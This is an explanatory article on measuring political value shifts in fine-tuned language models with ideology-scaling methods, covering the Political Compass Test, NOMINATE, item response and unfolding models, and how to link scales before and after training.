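# Measuring Value Shifts in Fine-Tuned Language Models with Ideology Scaling

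## Ideology scaling, fine-tuning and what a value shift means

Ideology scaling estimates political positions from recorded choices. Political scientists developed it for legislators, whose votes are public, and extended it to judges and survey respondents. Since about 2023, researchers have also asked political questions to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and some now analyse the answers with the same statistical methods. Companies and researchers often fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on new material. One use of ideology scaling is to test whether fine-tuning has changed the political values expressed in the model's answers.

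### A score that moved

Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, gave a popular online political quiz to Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, before and after fine-tuning it on summaries of scientific papers. The summaries were supposed to be politically neutral, but the model's average score moved by 4.28 points on the economic axis and 2.24 points on the social axis. Both axes run from −10 to +10.

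The Political Compass Test is a quiz with 62 items. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, count 7 on country and world, 14 on the economy, 18 on personal social values, 12 on wider society, 5 on religion and 6 on sex. Each item is a one-sentence statement, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". The respondent picks "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers gives two coordinates, one from economic left to right and one from libertarian to authoritarian. The website does not publish the weights, so outsiders cannot check how much each answer counts.

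Several things could have moved Mistral's score, and a change of values is only one of them.

Willingness to answer is another. Many models decline to take sides. When Röttger and colleagues presented the items without telling the models to choose, three of the four GPT models they tried gave no usable answer. Further training can change how readily a model gives an opinion. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained an open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on about a hundred answers naming a favourite sports team, and its ratings on political questions changed. One explanation Terry offers is that the model learned to voice opinions in general, since the original usually denies having any. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (Wachter, Radloff and colleagues, 2025) estimates refusal separately from political direction for this reason.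 Kamal and colleagues kept 2,693 of their 2,880 planned tests because some fine-tuned models could not answer every item.

A model may also tend to agree with any statement it is given. Röttger and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which GPT-3.5 looked much more centrist after the experimenters negated the statements, which is roughly what agreement bias would produce. Training that strengthened or weakened this tendency could shift the model's score without changing any of its political views.

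Wording also affects the scores. Röttger and colleagues asked an earlier version of the same Mistral model for its "perspective" on the statements, then asked how it "perceives" them, and its economic score went from −3.6 to −6.0. Kamal and colleagues averaged over ten phrasings, which reduces the influence of any single one, but they found that the effect of fine-tuning on Mistral varied with the phrasing.

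A model's answers can vary by chance because it usually picks its words partly at random, and because two training runs on the same data can produce slightly different models. Kamal and colleagues trained three copies with different random seeds and treated them as interchangeable. However, the scores they list for that comparison measure how well the copies summarise papers, so their political answers may still have differed. Kamal and colleagues treat the shift in Mistral's answers after training on scientific summaries as a reason to doubt that the test measures political leanings in models, rather than as evidence that Mistral acquired new politics. They argue that people do not change their answers after reading neutral text.

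### Fine-tuning, prompts and sampling

Given any stretch of text, a language model computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers first train it on a very large body of text to produce a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. If that text is a question, the base model may answer it or may add more questions. To make an assistant, called an instruct model, developers train the base model further, usually in two stages, which *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect instructions with good responses and adjust the model's weights, its internal numbers, to make those responses more probable. In preference optimisation, they use pairs of responses to the same request, one preferred and one rejected, and train the model to favour the preferred kind.

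Users can repeat the supervised stage with a small amount of their own data. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, changed the behaviour of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with sets of 50 to 200 examples. Some people fine-tune with a political aim. For *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), Rozado built a model called RightWingGPT from 31,848 text snippets, and it moved to the right on all four tests. Such cases show that questionnaire scores respond when the training has a known direction. Cases like Mistral's, where nobody intended a direction, are harder.

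A prompt is the text a model receives before it answers. It contains the question, the answer options and sometimes a role to play or a few sample answers. Prompting leaves the model's weights unchanged and affects only the current conversation, whereas fine-tuning changes the weights and affects every later conversation. The model generates its answer one token at a time, and a setting called temperature controls how random each choice is. Higher temperatures make unlikely tokens more likely to be chosen, and at zero the program always takes the most probable token. Even at zero, repeated runs can differ slightly, so careful studies ask each question several times. Kamal and colleagues found no significant effect of temperature on Political Compass scores in any of their four models.

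### From roll-call votes to positions

Ideology scaling is much older than language models. Political scientists have long tried to map legislators' positions from their recorded votes, and the simplest approach places everyone on a single line from left to right. Suppose five legislators, A to E, are on that line in order, and each votes for whichever outcome is closer.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
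| Bill 1 | yea | yea | yea | nay | nay |
| Bill 2 | yea | nay | nay | nay | nay |
| Bill 3 | nay | nay | yea | yea | yea |

Each bill splits the line at one cutting point. The first bill splits it between C and D, the second between A and B, and the third between B and C. A researcher starts with the columns shuffled and has to find the order that restores this pattern. Political scientists call the result a Guttman scale.

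Real votes contain exceptions, and the main advance of NOMINATE, the method of Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal, was a way to handle them. Poole's short history of the method, *NOMINATE*, dates it to 1982–83 at Carnegie-Mellon University. The two started with a program Poole had written in 1978, which searched for the order with the fewest exceptions and counted every exception equally. Rosenthal objected that this made no political sense, because Ted Kennedy siding with the arch-conservative Jesse Helms is a bigger anomaly than a moderate breaking with fellow moderates. So they borrowed a model of choice from economics, in which each legislator has an ideal point, the utility of an outcome falls with its distance from that point, and each vote has a random element. NOMINATE looks for the positions that make the observed votes most probable.

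Poole and Rosenthal (1983), in *A Spatial Model for Legislative Roll Call Analysis*, first tried the method on US Senate votes from 1979 to 1981. They point out that the distances between legislators can be estimated only because the votes contain errors, since a senator close to the cutting point wavers more often than one far from it. Votes without errors would give only the legislators' order. Voteview's *About the project* describes the public archive that grew out of this work, which contains every roll-call vote in the history of Congress and the estimated positions of the senators and representatives who cast them.

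Poole's history shows that legislators can end up near the centre under NOMINATE without holding moderate views. A legislator who votes by tossing a coin lands there because both answers are about equally probable at that point, and someone with strong but mixed views can land there too. Dennis Kucinich, a strongly pro-labour Democrat who opposed abortion, ranked as the third most liberal of 438 House members under the older program, but NOMINATE placed him at centre-left on the same votes. The same ambiguity arises for language models. *Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn and colleagues, 2025) reports that base models sit around the centre of its scale and that instruct versions sit further left. Part of that shift could come from a change in views, and part from near-random answers becoming consistent.

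For ordinary citizens, ideology scaling uses survey answers instead of votes. Carroll (2022), in *Ideal Point Estimation*, describes the field as a union of spatial theories of politics with psychometrics, the science of measuring mental traits from test answers. Psychometrics supplied item response models, which use the answers themselves to estimate how much each item reveals about a respondent, whereas the Political Compass Test uses a fixed formula. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, showed that averaging over many questions on one subject reduces the measurement error found in single questions. They traced much of the apparent instability in voters' views to this error, whereas a long tradition in American survey research held that most voters have unstable and incoherent views.

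Researchers can add a language model to such a data set as another respondent. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had 43 models respond to the same bills, court cases and survey questions as legislators, Supreme Court justices and voters.

### What "latent values" can mean for a model

In statistics, "latent" means only that a quantity isn't observed directly. A senator's latent position, θ, is a number that accounts for the senator's votes. It need not correspond to anything in the senator's mind, and whether a language model's θ corresponds to anything inside the model is more contentious.

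Aldahoul and colleagues define a model's ideology cautiously, as "relatively stable patterns of expressed positions" that appear when a researcher asks repeatedly, and they make no claim about beliefs or mental states. They note that scholars treat legislators the same way, because they can observe votes but not convictions. But they think the analogy has limits. Party identity, reputation and the discomfort of holding contradictory views all push people toward some coherence, and none of these acts on a model. A model's answers depend heavily on the wording of the prompt, the assigned role and the settings. On this view, a model has a family of response patterns, one for each role and set of instructions, rather than a single ideology. They told their models to answer as a voter, a justice or a member of the House, and they call the resulting estimates "role-conditioned".

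Bhatia and colleagues describe values in stronger terms, as latent positions that underlie a model's responses and that the model expresses through its stances on particular questions. In their example, a model asked "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" may answer neutrally before training and support immigration afterwards. To measure this, they sample five answers to each question, have another model judge how far each answer supports, opposes or stays neutral on the topic, and average over all the questions on that topic. Someone who holds the behavioural view could accept every number in this procedure, because it averages expressed stances and does not show that latent positions underlie them.

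Graham and colleagues provide more direct evidence on the stronger reading. They trained GPT-4.1 on 200 answers about economics, written with a right-wing or a left-wing slant, and its answers shifted in the matching direction on criminal justice, the environment and even holiday planning. Its answers to non-political questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed. They infer that the model picks up a "latent ideological identity" from the training data and applies it elsewhere. A single disposition would explain why answers on unrelated subjects shift together, but so would a role that training has made the default. Their own qualitative reading partly supports the role explanation. A model they had trained to talk like a snobbish professor of classical music gave right-wing answers on some subjects and left-leaning ones on the environment. They have not yet tested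 whether one identity drives all of these shifts, and leave that to future work.

Evidence on prompting favours the role-conditioned account, at least for recent models. In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) found that newer frontier models reliably adapt their political answers to the context a user supplies, while small and older ones do so weakly or erratically. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) cites an experiment by Törnberg and Schimmel in which scores changed when the person asking the same questions claimed a different identity. The assigned role does not explain everything, however, since Aldahoul and colleagues' main conclusions mostly held when they dropped the role instructions.

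The two readings require different evidence from a before-and-after study. The estimated shift is the difference between θ before training and θ after it. Under the behavioural reading, this shift describes the model's answers to the prompts used to measure it. A stable disposition would also have to appear under other prompts, including ones that look nothing like a questionnaire. Value drift, meaning a change in the positions a model expresses across situations, falls between the two. Establishing it takes more than one questionnaire but does not require a view about what the model believes.

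### Reliability and validity

In psychometrics, a measurement is reliable if repeating it under the same conditions gives nearly the same result. Aldahoul and colleagues checked this by giving their models identical prompts again and comparing the answers with Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that equals 1 when all answers match and about 0 when they match no more often than expected by chance. The median kappa was above 0.95, which is high, but the models ran at temperature zero, and paraphrased prompts are a harder test than identical ones.

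A measurement is valid if it measures what the researcher thinks it measures. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a 75-question Swiss voting questionnaire and then asked nine leading models to vote on 48 real federal referenda. Their questionnaire answers did not predict their votes. Models that leaned left on abstract questions voted much closer to the centre on actual proposals. Two of them voted no on 83 to 94% of the referenda, at similar rates for progressive and conservative proposals, which Barmettler interprets as aversion to change.

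A habit like that can be reliable. Suppose fine-tuning removed it, and the list of referenda contained more progressive proposals than conservative ones. The model would vote yes more often, its estimated position would move to the left, and a second run would reproduce the shift, even though the model's preference between progressive and conservative proposals had not changed.

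## How item response models turn answers into ideological positions

An item response model calculates the probability of each possible answer from the respondent's latent position and a few numbers that describe the item. These models come from educational testing, where the latent position is a pupil's ability. In the simplest, the Rasch model, the probability depends only on the gap between the pupil's ability and the question's difficulty. *Practical issues in implementing and understanding Bayesian ideal point estimation* gives the example of a person whose ability is 2.4 units above a question's difficulty, which makes the probability of a correct answer 0.92. The formula also applies to a legislature if we replace ability with a position between liberal and conservative, and the question with a bill. Political scientists can justify this use by deriving a slightly richer version of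 the formula from the spatial theory of voting.

### From distance to probability

Suppose a legislator with ideal point x must choose between two policies on a left–right line. A yea vote leads to the outcome ζ (zeta) and a nay vote to the outcome ψ (psi), which is often the status quo. Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004), in *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data*, assume quadratic loss, which means that the legislator's dissatisfaction with an outcome grows with the square of its distance from x. Each utility also has a random part, η or ν, for everything that distance leaves out:

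U(yea) = −(x − ζ)² + η

U(nay) = −(x − ψ)² + ν

The legislator votes yea when U(yea) is the larger of the two. Subtracting one from the other cancels the x² terms, and apart from the noise the difference is

(x − ψ)² − (x − ζ)² = 2(ζ − ψ)(x − (ζ + ψ)/2).

Although each utility is a curve, the difference between the two is linear in x. It is zero at the midpoint between the two outcomes, and its size grows steadily as the legislator's ideal point moves away from that midpoint.

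The probability of a yea is the probability that the noise, ν − η, is smaller than this difference. Normally distributed noise gives a probit model. If η and ν instead follow the extreme value distribution, which is common in economic models of choice, their difference follows a logistic distribution with some spread s. Writing θ for x, this gives the two-parameter logistic model:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))), where a = 2(ζ − ψ)/s and b = (ζ + ψ)/2.

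Gerrish and Blei (2012), in *The Issue-Adjusted Ideal Point Model*, report that the choice between probit and logistic makes little difference on legislative votes.

The difficulty b is the midpoint between the two policies, the same cutting point that splits the line in a Guttman scale. The discrimination a is large when the policies are far apart relative to the noise, and negative when the yea outcome lies to the left of the nay outcome. Because the formula contains only the ratio of the distance between the policies to the noise, a low value of a can mean either that a bill proposed a small change or that it proposed a large one and legislators voted on it erratically. The votes alone aren't enough to tell which. Many papers call the intercept, ab or −ab, the "difficulty", so a reader has to divide it by a and check the sign to find the cutting point.

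The derivation fits questionnaires less well than bills. Someone who disagrees with "the freer the market, the freer the people" has not chosen a stated alternative, so there is no obvious ψ. The formula still describes how answers vary with θ, but calling θ an ideal point requires an extra assumption.

For an item with a = 1.5 and b = 0, the probability of a yes is 1/(1 + exp(1.5)), or 0.18, at θ = −1 and 1/(1 + exp(0.75)), or 0.32, at θ = −0.5. A fine-tuned language model that made this half-unit move to the right would answer yes noticeably more often. A move of the same size from θ = −3 to θ = −2.5 would have almost no visible effect, because the probability rises only from 0.011 to 0.023. An item measures position best for respondents near its cutting point, so a questionnaire whose items all have cutting points near the centre is a poor instrument for a model with extreme answers.

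### Estimating a position from three answers

Estimation runs the formula backwards. Suppose a respondent says yes to item 1 (a = 1, b = −1), yes to item 2 (a = 1.5, b = 0) and no to item 3 (a = 2, b = 1). For any candidate value of θ, the likelihood is the probability of this whole pattern:

L(θ) = P₁(θ) × P₂(θ) × (1 − P₃(θ)).

| θ | Yes to item 1 | Yes to item 2 | No to item 3 | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
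| −1 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.090 |
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.322 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.406 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.360 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.108 |

The maximum-likelihood estimate is about θ = 0.59, where the likelihood peaks. The peak is broad, with a standard error of about 0.83, so three answers are too few to detect a half-unit shift. When the item parameters are known, the estimate depends only on the sum of the discriminations of the items answered yes, so a yes to item 3 counts twice as much as a yes to item 1.

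If the respondent had said yes to all three items, the likelihood would keep rising as θ increased and never peak. Bayesian models avoid this by multiplying the likelihood by a prior, a distribution describing which positions are plausible before anyone sees the answers. Vafa, Naidu and Blei (2020), in *Text-Based Ideal Points*, describe the usual choice, a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With that prior, the most probable position after three yeses is about 1.16. The prior also pulls the estimate for the original pattern towards the centre, from 0.59 to 0.34. This pull is negligible in a large data set, but Clinton and Jackman (2009), in *To Simulate or NOMINATE?*, concede that the prior can matter when there are few votes or when a legislator's record is extreme. A language model that gives the left-wing answer to every item on a short questionnaire meets both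 conditions, so its estimated position depends partly on the prior the researcher chooses.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that answers are independent once θ is given. Party discipline can break this assumption, because it pushes a whole group of legislators the same way on the same vote. When Clinton, Jackman and Rivers fitted the standard model to the US Senate of 1997–98, the Democrats' positions did not overlap with the Republicans'. They then added a term to each close vote for how much more one party was pushed towards a yea than the other, and found a significant difference on 93 of the 277 close votes. Even with the smallest of these differences, an otherwise undecided Democrat would vote yea with probability 0.73 and an otherwise undecided Republican with probability 0.27. With the extra terms in the model, the most conservative Democrat, John Breaux, had about the same position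 as the most liberal Republicans. Clinton and colleagues do not attribute all of the difference between the parties to party pressure, because lobbyists who target one party would produce the same pattern.

In the standard model, party influence can only show up as a change in θ. Agreement bias in a language model poses the same problem. If yes is the right-wing answer to most items on a questionnaire, training that makes the model more agreeable will raise its θ. To separate party influence from position, Clinton and colleagues had to assume that party influence was absent on lopsided votes. A researcher studying agreement bias needs a comparable assumption about which items the bias does not affect.

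### Graded answers

Many questionnaires, including the Political Compass Test, offer more than two options. A researcher could merge them into yes and no, but that would discard the difference between a firm answer and a mild one. The generalized partial credit model, which Muraki (1992), in *A Generalized Partial Credit Model*, developed, keeps them separate by treating the scale as a series of steps. Between any two neighbouring options, the choice follows the two-parameter logistic model with its own difficulty. Four options have three steps, b₁, b₂ and b₃, and the options' probabilities are proportional to

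- strongly disagree: 1
- disagree: exp(a(θ − b₁))
- agree: exp(a(θ − b₁) + a(θ − b₂))
- strongly agree: exp(a(θ − b₁) + a(θ − b₂) + a(θ − b₃)).

Dividing each value by the sum of all the values makes the probabilities add up to 1. An earlier model by Masters had the same steps but assumed that all items discriminate equally, while Muraki's model lets discrimination vary between items. Muraki also split each step into a location for the whole item and a threshold for the particular step, so a researcher can separate how far right a statement lies from how far apart its answer options are.

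With a = 1.5 and steps at −1, 0 and 1, the half-unit move from the earlier example changes the answers as follows.

| θ | Strongly disagree | Disagree | Agree | Strongly agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 44.8% | 44.8% | 10.0% | 0.5% |
| −0.5 | 23.7% | 50.1% | 23.7% | 2.5% |

Much of the change is from "strongly disagree" to "disagree", which a yes-or-no coding would miss. But the extra detail carries a risk. If training taught a model only to avoid the word "strongly", its answers would become milder without changing sides on any item, and its estimated position would move towards the centre.

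### Three ways to scale a legislature

The three-answer example took the item parameters as given, but with roll-call votes the researcher has to estimate them together with the positions. A one-dimensional model of the 100 senators and 534 non-unanimous votes of 1997–98 has 1,168 unknowns: a position for each senator, and a discrimination and a difficulty for each vote.

Clinton and colleagues estimate the positions and item parameters together using Markov chain Monte Carlo, a simulation method. If the legislators' utilities were known, ordinary regression could find the positions from the item parameters, or the item parameters from the positions. The program starts from rough guesses and alternates between these steps, adding random variation each time, often for hundreds of thousands of rounds. The spread of the values it generates for each quantity measures the uncertainty of that estimate.

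W-NOMINATE, a later version of Poole and Rosenthal's program, uses a different utility function. In *Scaling Roll Call Votes with wnominate in R*, Poole, Lewis and colleagues model the utility of an outcome as a bell curve centred on the legislator's ideal point. The program estimates the vote parameters, then the positions, then the constants that set the curve's height and width, repeating these steps until the results barely change.

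Clinton and Jackman say the two methods usually agree because a bell curve and a quadratic have almost the same shape near the ideal point. The methods differ for legislators far from both outcomes. Under quadratic loss, the farther away legislators are, the more strongly they prefer the nearer outcome. Under a bell curve, very distant legislators care little which outcome wins, so a surprising vote has less effect on the estimate.

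Principal components analysis estimates positions without a theory of voting. In the version Clinton and colleagues use, the researcher subtracts each legislator's average and each vote's average from the table of votes, then correlates every pair of legislators. The positions are the leading eigenvector of that correlation table, which is the single set of scores that best reproduces the correlations. This method is fast, and both other methods use it for starting values, but it treats yeas and nays as if they were measurements on a continuous scale.

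| | W-NOMINATE | Bayesian item response model | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | Bell curve | Quadratic | None |
| Noise | Extreme value | Normal or extreme value | None |
| Missing votes | Skipped in the likelihood | Drawn afresh from the model in each round | Skipped for each pair of legislators |
| Uncertainty | Repeated simulation, on request | Spread of the simulated values | None |

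Clinton and colleagues compared W-NOMINATE, a Bayesian model and principal components on votes from the 1999–2000 House of Representatives. W-NOMINATE drops votes with less than 2.5% on the losing side and legislators who voted fewer than 20 times. This left 871 roll calls and excluded Bob Livingston, who had resigned after 19 votes. The Bayesian model used 1,073 roll calls and produced a position for every legislator. The two sets of positions still correlated at 0.996. They differed mainly among the most liberal Democrats, whom the Bayesian model separated better because it used more of the lopsided votes. Principal components separated legislators at the extremes less well than either of the other methods.

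That agreement comes from a large table of votes that a single dimension fits very well. A study of a dozen language models and 60 items has far less data, so the choice of method, prior and exclusion rule can matter more.

None of the three methods accounts for why an answer is missing. Clinton and Jackman treat abstentions as missing at random, which is a reasonable approximation when a senator misses a vote because of travel. But if a language model mainly declines questions to which it would otherwise give right-wing answers, its remaining answers would place it too far to the left.

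### Origin, unit and direction

In an item response model, the probability of a yes depends only on the product a(θ − b), and many different sets of numbers give the same product. For the respondent at θ = −1 and the item with a = 1.5 and b = 0, the product is −1.5. If we double every position and difficulty, add 3 to each, and halve every discrimination, the respondent moves to θ = 1 and the item has a = 0.75 and b = 3. The product is still −1.5, and the probability of a yes is still 0.18. Both versions fit any set of votes equally well, so the choice between them is a convention, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

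Direction is arbitrary too. Reversing the sign of every position, difficulty and discrimination turns left into right and leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

So the researcher has to fix the scale by convention. One way is to fix the positions of two legislators, for example Ted Kennedy at −1 and Jesse Helms at +1, which sets the origin, the unit and the direction. Another is to give all the positions a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but the researcher must then still decide which end to call conservative. In W-NOMINATE, positions lie between −1 and 1, and the user must name a legislator who belongs on the positive side.

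These conventions affect how to read a reported shift. If the researcher has standardised the positions, a shift of 0.5 means half a standard deviation among the respondents in that data set. The same change in a language model's answers would give a larger number on a scale standardised over a group of similar chatbots than on one standardised over members of Congress. Separate runs of the program may also produce scales with different origins and units, so a before-and-after comparison needs some way to link the scales.

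### Several dimensions

A one-dimensional model fits some legislators badly. Gerrish and Blei fitted one to the House votes of 2009–10, and it classified 98% of all votes correctly but only 80% of those cast by Ron Paul, a Republican who consistently opposed military involvement abroad. The model gave him a moderate position on the left–right scale, even though his views on particular issues were firm and consistent.

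With two dimensions, each respondent has two coordinates and each item has two discriminations:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − c))).

In two dimensions, the cutting point becomes a cutting line, and a₁ and a₂ determine its angle. An item with a₁ = 1.5 and a₂ = 0 separates people only along the first axis.

Adding a dimension also makes the direction of the axes arbitrary. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives the same item discriminations of about 1.06 in size on both axes, but every respondent's probability of saying yes stays the same. Because the answers fit every rotation equally well, the researcher has to choose one and then name the axes, for example "economic" and "social", after looking at which items line up with them. Clinton and colleagues state that a model with d dimensions needs d(d + 1) restrictions on the positions. Two dimensions therefore need six restrictions, two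 to fix the origin and four to keep the axes from being stretched, skewed or turned. Fixing both coordinates of three legislators is enough.

Gerrish and Blei call interpreting additional axes painstaking because it often requires careful study of the original votes, so they use the text of each bill instead. Their model gives each lawmaker one general position plus adjustments for named issues such as health or taxation. On a bill about the AmeriCorps volunteer programme, a standard one-dimensional model misclassified 31 of 408 votes, while theirs misclassified one. If fine-tuning changed a language model's answers on immigration but not on taxes, issue adjustments would be easier to interpret than coordinates on unnamed axes.

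### Positions that move over time

The models so far give each respondent one position for the whole data set. Martin and Quinn (2002), in *Dynamic Ideal Point Estimation via Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, let the positions of US Supreme Court justices change over time. Their data cover 29 justices and 3,450 cases from 1953 to 1999. At most nine justices voted on any case, so most of the table of justices by cases is empty.

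Their model gives each justice a separate position for every annual term. The prior for each term is a normal distribution centred on the justice's position in the term before:

θ(this term) ~ Normal(θ(last term), Δ).

The researcher sets Δ, the evolution variance. At Δ = 0, a justice's estimated position can never change. When Δ is very large, the position in each term is estimated separately, from an average of 70 cases. Martin and Quinn chose 0.1 for every justice except William O. Douglas, whose votes were so extreme that they had to set Δ at 0.001.

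Giving a justice one fixed position can hide movement over a career. Harry Blackmun's fixed estimate is −0.04, almost exactly in the centre, but in the dynamic version he starts well to the right of centre and retires well to the left. Martin and Quinn also tested how far their conclusions depended on Δ, which controls how much movement the model allows. Several justices still drifted when Δ was 0.01, but their estimated positions became fairly flat over time at values close to 0.001. The size of an estimated movement therefore depends partly on the researcher's choice of Δ.

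Someone fine-tuning a language model could save copies of it during training and treat them as successive terms. But a random walk with a small Δ suits gradual change, so it would spread a sudden jump over several neighbouring copies. Martin and Quinn also caution that if justices vote strategically, the model measures the preferences their votes reveal, which may change even when their convictions have not.

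### When both extremes give the same answer

In the two-parameter model, the probability of a yes always rises or always falls as θ increases. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery (2023), in *Ends Against the Middle*, study cases in which it rises over part of the range of θ and falls over another. Two survey respondents can disagree with the same statement for opposite reasons, and liberal and conservative justices can dissent from the same ruling with contradictory arguments. A small increase in the minimum wage might lose votes on the left because it is too small and on the right because it is too large.

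Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez is the best-known example of a misplaced legislator. She belongs to "the Squad", a group of progressive House Democrats who sometimes vote with Republicans against their own party's bills. In November 2021, for example, all six members opposed a bipartisan infrastructure bill to keep up pressure for a larger social programme. NOMINATE treats voting with Republicans as evidence of being closer to them, whatever the reason for the vote. Seo, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *ℓ0-Regularized Item Response Theory Model for Robust Ideal Point Estimation*, point out that NOMINATE ranks Ocasio-Cortez as more conservative than 69% of House Democrats in 2019–20.

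Seo and colleagues keep the standard curve and add a correction for individual votes that don't fit it. The correction is zero for most votes, and a vote with a nonzero correction has less influence on the legislator's position. With this change, Ocasio-Cortez's estimated position moves to the progressive wing of the party.

Unfolding models change the curve itself. One way to build such a model is to extend the earlier derivation by giving a no two possible meanings. Place the yes outcome at 0, a "no, it goes too far" outcome at −2 and a "no, it doesn't go far enough" outcome at 2. With quadratic loss and extreme value noise of spread 1, the probability of a yes is

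P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(4θ − 4) + exp(−4θ − 4)).

The probability of a yes is 96% at θ = 0, 50% at −1 and 1, and only 2% at −2 and 2. Both kinds of no, one at each end of the scale, are recorded as the same answer, so the model uses the respondent's other answers to infer which of the two it was. If one of the two no outcomes moves far enough away, almost nobody chooses it, and the curve only rises or only falls, as in the standard model.

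This matters for fine-tuning because a large shift can look like a small one, or like a shift in the opposite direction. If training moves a language model from the moderate left to the far left, it might now reject modest left-wing proposals in the questionnaire as inadequate. A two-parameter item response model would move its estimated position to the right with each rejection. Strongly worded statements are less prone to this problem because few respondents would find them too moderate.

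Unfolding models change which members of Congress count as extreme. *A Novel Class of Unfolding Models for Binary Preference Data* (2023) compares two of them with the standard Bayesian model. Both rank the most extreme Democrats quite differently from the standard model, and both place the Republicans Justin Amash and Matt Gaetz at the extreme of the House in 2019–20. Amash and Gaetz often voted against their own party alongside the most left-wing Democrats.

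A more flexible curve can also show patterns that the votes don't support. *Logit unfolding choice models for binary data* (2024) examines a House resolution that all Republicans and three Democrats, including Ocasio-Cortez, opposed. A probit unfolding model gave Democrats at the far left a fairly low probability of voting yes, which three votes hardly justify. The same model put a small dip in its curve for a resolution that split the House strictly along party lines, though the curve should not have dipped there. The logistic version did better on both votes.

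## What a before-and-after comparison needs

A difference between two estimates of θ reflects a real change of position only if both estimates are on the same scale and the items work the same way before and after training. The difference also has to be larger than measurement error alone would usually produce.

### Why separate scalings cannot be subtracted

Adding a constant c to every position and every difficulty changes none of the probabilities, because a((θ + c) − (b + c)) = a(θ − b), so each fit of the item response model can place zero at a different point. Suppose a company fine-tunes 30 language models on the same conservative material, and each moves 0.5 units to the right. A researcher fits one item response model to the answers from before training and another to the answers from after, and the software sets the average position to 0 in both. Every language model then has the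 same position in both fits, so subtracting gives a shift of zero. The move appears instead as a 0.5 drop in every item's difficulty. The measured shift therefore depends on which other models are in the data set. If the company had fine-tuned only one of the 30, the average would hardly have changed and nearly all of that model's shift would have been visible.

Lewis and Tausanovitch (2013) show the same problem with senators and survey respondents in *Has Joint Scaling Solved the Achen Objection to Miller and Stokes?* If the two groups share no items and no members, the data cannot show where the senators stand relative to the public.

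One shared item is enough to connect two scales, provided that it works the same way on both occasions. Write θ′, a′ and b′ for the values from the second run. The conversion to the first scale is θ = Aθ′ + B, and the shared item gives

A = a′/a and B = b − Ab′.

If the item has a = 1.5 and b = 0 in the first run and a′ = 0.75 and b′ = 3 in the second, then A = 0.5 and B = −1.5. A model at θ′ = 1 in the second run is at θ = −1 on the first scale.

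A single item always yields a conversion, even if training has changed how the item works. With several shared items, each gives its own A and B, and if these differ by more than sampling error, at least one item has changed. Lewis and Tausanovitch base their statistical tests on this comparison. But no such test can detect a change that affects every item equally. If training lowered the model's cutting points on all the items by 0.5, the items would all give the same A and B, and the change would look like a shift in θ.

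### Anchor items, bridging respondents and fixed parameters

To use anchor items, a researcher fixes the items' parameters at their values from the first measurement when estimating the second. Lewis and Tausanovitch stress that a repeated question can serve as an anchor only if respondents turn their positions into answers in the same way each time. Fine-tuning can break this condition for particular items. Suppose the training material argues for rent control, and the model switches its answers on three housing items and nothing else. On a questionnaire of 20 items with a = 1.5 and cutting points at the model's position, those three answers move the estimate by about 0.4 units, which looks like a general move to the left. Estimating θ again without the housing items would show whether the other answers had moved too.

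Anchors can connect groups that otherwise have little in common. *Using Joint Scaling Methods to Study Ideology and Representation* places 11,245 survey respondents from eighteen Latin American countries on one scale, using their ratings of leaders known throughout the region, such as Fidel Castro and Barack Obama. The method works only if ratings of Castro relate to ideology in the same way in every country.

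Bridging respondents appear in both data sets, and the researcher assumes that their positions are the same in each. Lipman, Moser and Rodriguez (2023), in *Explaining Differences in Voting Patterns Across Voting Domains Using Hierarchical Bayesian Models*, compare how members of the US House vote on procedure and on the final passage of bills. With d dimensions, d + 1 bridging legislators are enough to connect the two scales, so a single left–right line needs two. Choosing them is difficult because, as Lipman and colleagues point out, party leaders are natural candidates but may also be the legislators whose behaviour is most interesting to study. Lewis and Tausanovitch describe a similar problem after a landslide election: nobody can measure how far each member of Congress has moved without first assuming that certain members have not. Lipman and colleagues avoid choosing bridges in advance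 by estimating, from the votes, how likely each legislator is to be one.

An open language model has an advantage as a bridge because, if nobody changes its weights, it will have the same response probabilities next month, given the same prompt and settings. A researcher who has to replace part of a questionnaire can link the old and new versions by giving both to several models whose weights stay unchanged. But unchanged weights don't guarantee that a model will show the same leaning on different questions. Barmettler's models leaned further left on the Swiss questionnaire than on the referenda, so using them as bridges between the two would have misaligned the scales.

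The researcher can also estimate the item parameters once, on a large reference population, and reuse them for all later measurements. Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman (2026) did this in *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries*, fitting their model only to survey answers from 1.14 million people. They set zero at the world's median respondent and made one unit equal to one human standard deviation. They can then add new respondents without moving anyone already on the scale. A companion study has placed 65 language models on the same scale.

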